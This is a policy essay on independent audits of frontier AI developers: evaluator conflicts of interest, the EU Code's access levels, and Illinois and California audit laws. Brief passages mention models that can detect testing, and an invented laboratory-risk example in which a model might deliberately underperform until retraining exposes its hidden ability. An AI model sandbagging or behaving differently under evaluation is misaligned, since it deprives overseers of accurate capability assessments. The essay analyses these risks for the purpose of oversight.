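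Anthropic's arrangement is better for the public in one respect, because METR can publish its reports, though it can't order Anthropic to do anything. Bank examiners' reports are confidential, so depositors have to trust the regulator to act on them. An AI regulator that copied bank examination completely would have the power to act, but outsiders might lose the reports they can now read.

Banking also shows why a levy isn't enough if companies can choose who examines them. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide moved its bank from the Comptroller to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had a reputation for being more lenient and was funded by fees from the firms it supervised. Congress abolished that office after the financial crisis. An AI evaluator with public status and pooled funding could have a similar incentive to be lenient if its income rose with the number of developers that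 chose it.

### Overseeing the evaluators

Brundage and colleagues recommend accreditation for auditors and an "auditor of auditors". To accredit an evaluator, a recognised body would check its competence and independence before developers and the public rely on it. The body could ask Accenture how much its Claude business earns, whether Faculty's evaluators share managers or bonuses with the staff who sell Claude, and who at Accenture can change a report. The auditor of auditors would continue to check evaluators' work after accreditation.

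Such an overseer could also provide the confidential second reading that METR's heavily redacted November assessment of Anthropic lacked.

The question of who appoints and pays would also apply to the overseer, although one body is easier to watch than twenty evaluators. Accreditation could also keep newcomers out. METR staff helped write the recommendations, and standards modelled on METR's practice might suit METR better than they would suit a small university group. Anthropic proposes public resources for new evaluators alongside licensing, which would help newcomers.

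In the same framework, Anthropic also offers an option that would give evaluators more bargaining power. A government agency could bar a developer from releasing further models if its evaluator lacked sufficient independence, time or access. The developer would then need a credible evaluator to sell its products, so it could no longer refuse access with almost no consequences.

### Large firms and nonprofits

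Large commercial firms have advantages as evaluators. Accenture can assign many more people than METR, serve several developers at once and spread the fixed cost of security over a huge business. Consulting firms are used to holding competing clients' secrets. They can also survive losing a client when the same loss would ruin a small evaluator. If the full $1 billion went into evaluation at Anthropic, it would average $200 million a year, nearly three times METR's $71 million.

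But Accenture's lead may be smaller than it looks from the number of staff. The 30,000 people it planned to train on Claude were to learn how to use and sell it. Few of them could design a test for a model that can tell when it is being tested, and Faculty has to compete with METR, the developers and government institutes for people who can.

Nonprofits such as METR have no products to sell alongside their reports, and their reputation depends almost entirely on whether people believe them. But they are small, and their staff often know the developers' staff socially or might want to work for the developers. The Straits Times reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against letting a handful of organisations control the oversight. His warning applies as much to reliance on METR as to a market dominated by consulting firms.

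Accenture is well placed to test thousands of ways businesses might connect Claude to their systems, because that takes many people and knowledge of real deployments. Accenture also sells Claude, but this conflict of interest matters less for such tests if others can repeat them. Judging whether Anthropic has taken a catastrophic risk seriously depends much more on the evaluator's discretion, and readers often can't check the evidence, so that work should go to an evaluator that doesn't sell Claude.

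If Accenture both evaluates Claude and sells it, it should at least separate the evaluators from the sales staff. METR already has a similar barrier for secrecy. According to Clubic, even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work. At Accenture, a barrier could stop the head of the Claude business from reading or editing the evaluators' drafts, and the pay of Faculty's evaluators could be independent of Claude sales. Accenture's senior executives would still profit from both businesses, so someone outside the firm's management should make the final decision to publish.

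## Legal duties to admit auditors: the EU and the US states

METR and Accenture work inside Anthropic at its invitation, which Anthropic can withdraw. A law could instead require developers to admit auditors. By late 2026 the European Union had a voluntary code calling for outside testing, and a regulator that could itself demand access to models. Illinois had passed a law requiring outside audits of the largest developers from 2028, and California had passed two laws about auditors.

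### What the EU asks for

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable models, whose failures could do harm on a large scale. The Act requires these developers to evaluate their models but doesn't require them to involve outsiders. The request to involve outsiders comes from the Code of Practice, which the European Commission released in July 2025 as one way of complying with the Act.

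A company that signs the Code must have qualified independent evaluators assess each such model, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). It is exempt if the model is comparable to one already shown to be safe, or if the company has made reasonable efforts to find a qualified evaluator and failed. The second exception is realistic, since few people can do this work, but it means that a shortage of evaluators suspends the duty.

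The Code calls for "appropriate" access without defining the word. The institute's summary lists as examples a model's internal activity, its written reasoning and versions with the fewest safeguards, but a developer could argue that a particular test needs only some of these. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) gives some guidance, stating that appropriate measures will often mean at least the state of the art, unless the company can conclusively rule out the risk with a less advanced method.

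Companies don't have to sign the Code. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that they may show that they comply with the Act in another way. A company that did so could try to do without outside evaluators.

The Commission's own power is harder to avoid. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to request information, demand access to models and order recalls. Under the AI Act, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can fine a company that refuses access up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. METR has no such power when it asks for access. But the Commission can evaluate a model only when the information it has gathered is not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk. This makes the power better suited to investigating a suspected problem than to routine testing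 before every release.

### Three access levels

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) tries to give "appropriate" a concrete meaning. The Code describes three standards that a measure might meet: best practice, which developers generally accept; the state of the art, which is the forefront of research and practice; and more innovative methods that go further. The paper proposes an Access Level for each, describing what an evaluator receives. These levels are different from the AI Assurance Levels, which describe what a reader has to assume.

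| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Standard in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries to several versions, including some trained without safeguards, with raw reasoning and filters that can be turned off | Hidden instructions, topics in and left out of the training data, how the safeguards work and perform, statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days | Best practice |
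| AL2 | AL1, plus retraining on the evaluator's own data, output probabilities and the filters' responses | AL1, plus settings for tools and a detailed account of internal test methods | At least 20 business days | State of the art |
| AL3 | AL2, plus full access to internal activity and to the filters themselves | AL2, plus a breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports and staff access rules | More than 20 business days | More innovative |

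Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for a significant jump in ability, and AL3 when the decision to release depends on the result. They call AL1 black-box, though it includes more access than most outsiders have had. The 20 business days come from the Code, which describes that as long enough for most evaluations. Outside evaluators had at most a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and METR had three weeks with GPT-5, both less than 20 business days.

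Suppose a developer hires evaluators to find out whether a new model could help a novice with dangerous laboratory work. The numbers here are invented. At AL1, the evaluators ask a version without safeguards 200 practical questions, and it answers 80 correctly. Its reasoning shows no sign that it is deliberately underperforming, and the developer states that no internal result contradicts the evaluators' result. The evaluators report that the model has a modest ability to help.

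At AL2, the evaluators also retrain the model on 30 worked examples, too few to teach it the other answers, and its score rises to 140. The model had most of the knowledge all along, so the AL1 report would have been falsely reassuring. Output probabilities help in a different way. If the model gives a particular one-word dangerous answer 0.2% of the time, the chance that 500 samples all miss it is

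0.998⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

An evaluator who can see the probabilities could find that answer with a single query.

At AL3, a breakdown of the training data shows that the developer filtered out biology papers in English but missed many in other languages. The evaluators repeat their questions in those languages and get even better results. They also learn from the full internal reports whether the developer's staff had already noticed the gap.

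Charnock and colleagues regard AL1 as the minimum under the Code, which seems too generous to the developer in this example. If a company may fall short of the state of the art only when it can conclusively rule out the risk, a score of 80 out of 200 hardly justifies stopping at AL1. The developer would probably disagree, and Charnock and colleagues concede that the Code leaves room for such arguments.

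The levels will also change, because two of the three standards depend on what developers already do. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outsider with white-box access to a closed model, and of no developer that had allowed more than 20 business days. By November, OpenAI had agreed to let Goodfire study its models' internal activity and to give Apollo four months. Developers that give evaluators more access or time can raise the standard for everyone, but if all developers gave less, evaluators would find it harder to argue that the Code entitles them to more.

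### Illinois and California

Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes it as a shift from self-reporting to verification. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on July 6, 2026, and said that Congress should be passing similar legislation but had been unwilling (WTTW News, *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks*, 2026).

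California's governor signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on September 9. The table compares them with Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, using the texts published by the Illinois General Assembly, GovBuddy (*SB 813*, 2026) and CalMatters (*AB 1405*, 2026). The figures for the Illinois fines come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

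| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty on developers | An audit every year from 2028 | None | None |
| Who may audit | A competent third party, if neither side has a financial interest in the other | Anyone, but the state will designate auditors with proven expertise | From 2029, only auditors on a state register |
| What the auditor may see | All materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit | No right of access | No right of access |
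| Who receives a report | The developer, then the public and the state in redacted form | The state, but only about the auditor's own methods and funding | The developer |
| What may be withheld | Trade secrets and material affecting cybersecurity, public safety or national security | The same, from the auditor's report on itself | The whole report, since nobody has to publish it |
| Penalty | Fines of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | Loss of the designation | Removal from the register and referral to the Attorney General |

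### What an Illinois auditor checks

Illinois's SB 315 applies its audit duty to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies hold the records themselves, whereas the employers bound by New York's Local Law 144 had to get them from their vendors.

The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law's requirements for safety frameworks. Each developer must write and follow a framework covering ten subjects, including how it recognises dangerous abilities, protects its weights and manages the risks of using models internally. The auditor therefore largely checks the developer against its own rules. A developer with a vague framework could pass easily, and the law doesn't require the auditor to assess whether the models are safe.

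But the same part of the law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and it entitles the auditor to unredacted versions of everything the Act requires the developer to publish. METR needed both the public and unredacted versions of Anthropic's risk report to discover that the public one understated how much the company's research was accelerating. An Illinois auditor could make the same comparison without depending on the developer's goodwill.

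The auditor's right of access is limited. The developer can require the auditor to read documents on site and can forbid notes and copies. The audit provisions grant access to "materials" but don't mention interviews with staff or queries to a model. An auditor could argue that a model counts as material, but the provisions don't specify who would settle this quickly enough for the audit to continue.

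The developer has 30 days after receiving the report to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and to send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. It must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as secrecy allows. That is better than METR's arrangement for the Frontier Risk Report, in which minor redactions went unmentioned. But it is worse than METR's terms at Anthropic in that the developer explains the redactions and the Act gives the auditor no right to dispute them in public. The state can also ask for access to the report, but the developer may redact that copy too, so possibly only the auditor would know if the developer removed something it shouldn't have.

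Only the Attorney General can enforce the Act, according to Latham & Watkins. For a company just above the revenue threshold, the maximum fine for a first violation is 0.2% of annual revenue. A company earning billions may lose less from the fine than from the delay an unwelcome audit could cause, so harm to its reputation would probably deter it more than the fine.

### California's rules for a market that barely exists

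California regulates AI auditors but doesn't require anyone to hire one. Both of its laws concern audits of the internal controls a company needs to comply with California law. SB 53, the state's law on frontier AI, requires large developers to publish a safety framework but not to have an outsider check it. SB 813 explicitly does not require anyone to undergo an audit as a condition of developing or deploying AI.

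A developer might still want an audit because SB 813 makes it relevant but not conclusive evidence if someone sues over harm from an AI system. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described an earlier version of the bill in which a state commission would publish minimum standards and a more demanding set for safety. The final law instead gives an existing agency until January 1, 2028 to write the criteria for designating auditors, with help from working groups that must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

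AB 1405 has more immediate lessons for the voluntary programmes. Each audit report must state any "material gaps" in the evidence or access the auditor had, which Transluce and Apollo had to negotiate with OpenAI. An auditor may not assess controls it helped to design, and nobody working on an audit may discuss a job with the company during it. But the report goes to the developer, so the public may never read about the gaps.

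An earlier draft of AB 1405 also barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after an audit. The final law dropped this, so an auditor could sign a favourable report and apply for a job at the company soon afterwards. The law still bars anyone from auditing a company if they worked for it on the subject of the audit during the previous 12 months.

California's test of independence is broader than Illinois's. It excludes an auditor with any business relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity, and Accenture's joint business group with Anthropic looks like such a relationship. Illinois excludes an auditor with a "financial interest" in the developer, a term its definitions do not cover, so Accenture could argue that selling a company's product is different from having a stake in the company. In California, licensed accountants can satisfy AB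 1405 by following their profession's rules.

It is unclear which existing work AB 1405 would cover. It probably would not cover METR's study of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, because that study measured the pace of research rather than compliance. It probably would cover a review of whether Anthropic follows its SB 53 framework, and from 2029 METR would have to register before doing one, even at Anthropic's request.

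### The White House accord

The White House accord of September 2026 commits its six signatories only to working with an independent auditor or evaluator. A signatory can offer its auditor very little and still claim to keep the promise, and it faces no fine for breaking it. The Illinois law requires a developer to commission a report every year, even if it disliked the previous one.

The accord has been faster than the Illinois law. OpenAI announced four embedded assessors, which it linked to the accord, more than a year before the first Illinois audits can fall due. Those assessors can also examine models and training records, access that the Illinois law doesn't clearly guarantee. Voluntary access can therefore go further than the law requires, but only for as long as the developer wants it to.

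The accord can't replace the Illinois audit because it is voluntary. SB 315 lets developers comply with a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead, but only if state officials designate it and it requires independent audits that are substantially equivalent to those in Illinois, or stricter.

### Cost, security and conflicting rules

The audit fee is unlikely to be a problem for the companies that Illinois covers. Brundage and colleagues estimated that a moderate audit would cost $1 million or more, and $1 million is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company subject to the duty. Staff time could be a bigger burden. Charnock and colleagues warn that the employees who can arrange secure access may be scarce and already busy. They suggest appointing one person to deal with the evaluators and following common standards, so that each evaluation doesn't need a new negotiation.

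*California is deciding who may verify AI* discusses the passage of SB 813 alongside METR's use of free credits from OpenAI to investigate OpenAI's agents. Neither Californian law specifies who should pay for the computing power used in audits, so auditors may continue to depend on credits from the company they are examining.

The security objection applies more to the EU's model tests than to the Illinois audit, where the developer can keep every document on its premises. Charnock and colleagues point out that output probabilities can reveal a model's internal dimensions, but they still think AL2 is achievable because developers can use restricted interfaces, confidentiality agreements and other familiar safeguards. A drawback of the fixed 20-day testing period is that the developer may change the model during it and release a version the evaluators did not test.

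Lawyers disagree about how far the state laws conflict. Levi and colleagues call them a "patchwork", but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the Illinois law closely follows the definitions and thresholds of the California and New York laws and stops local governments from making their own AI rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's view is more convincing on audits, because the Illinois audit adds a duty without contradicting the other laws, and SB 813 directs California's agency to accept audits prepared for similar requirements where practicable. Some duplication will remain between Illinois and the EU, because an annual check of a company's compliance can't replace a test of a new model.

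The California Chamber of Commerce opposed an earlier draft of AB 1405 on different grounds. According to Citizen Portal, it argued that the bill was "premature" because AI auditing lacked objective standards, and that a register without them would breed distrust. The bill's drafters partly conceded the point in the final text, which tells auditors to follow recognised standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available". Registration might then make an auditor look more reliable than it has been shown to be, even though the register must carry a notice that the state does not endorse anyone listed. But standards are unlikely to mature if nobody does audits, so the lack of standards is a better reason to treat early audits cautiously than to postpone them.

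### What a right of access leaves unsolved

When the law requires a developer to be audited, the auditor can insist on seeing a document more firmly than METR could in its pilot, which any company was free to leave. But Illinois law still lets the developer choose its auditor and choose again the following year, so it prevents neither evaluator shopping nor the auditor's fear of losing the contract.

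Requiring companies to hire auditors also does not create skilled ones. METR spent around 28 person-weeks on one question at Anthropic. If an Illinois audit took as long on each of the framework's ten subjects, it would take 280 person-weeks, or about six people working for a year. Auditing eight developers (a hypothetical number) would take almost 50 people working for a year. Checking compliance should be quicker than METR's research, but the Illinois law requires auditors to draw on experts in frontier safety, who are scarce.

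The auditors will also be newcomers, and they can have a right to all necessary materials without knowing which materials exist. Annual audits should help if the same firm returns, but a ban on notes would slow its learning. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack found gaps in their evidence by comparing records from different sources, which is very hard to do from memory.

Staff could tell an auditor where to look, as OpenAI's researchers did in that investigation, but a right to documents doesn't make staff willing to talk. AB 1405 protects an auditor's employees if they report the auditor's misconduct, but not an engineer at the developer who tells the auditor that the records are incomplete. California could extend the protection to that engineer without giving auditors access to more documents.
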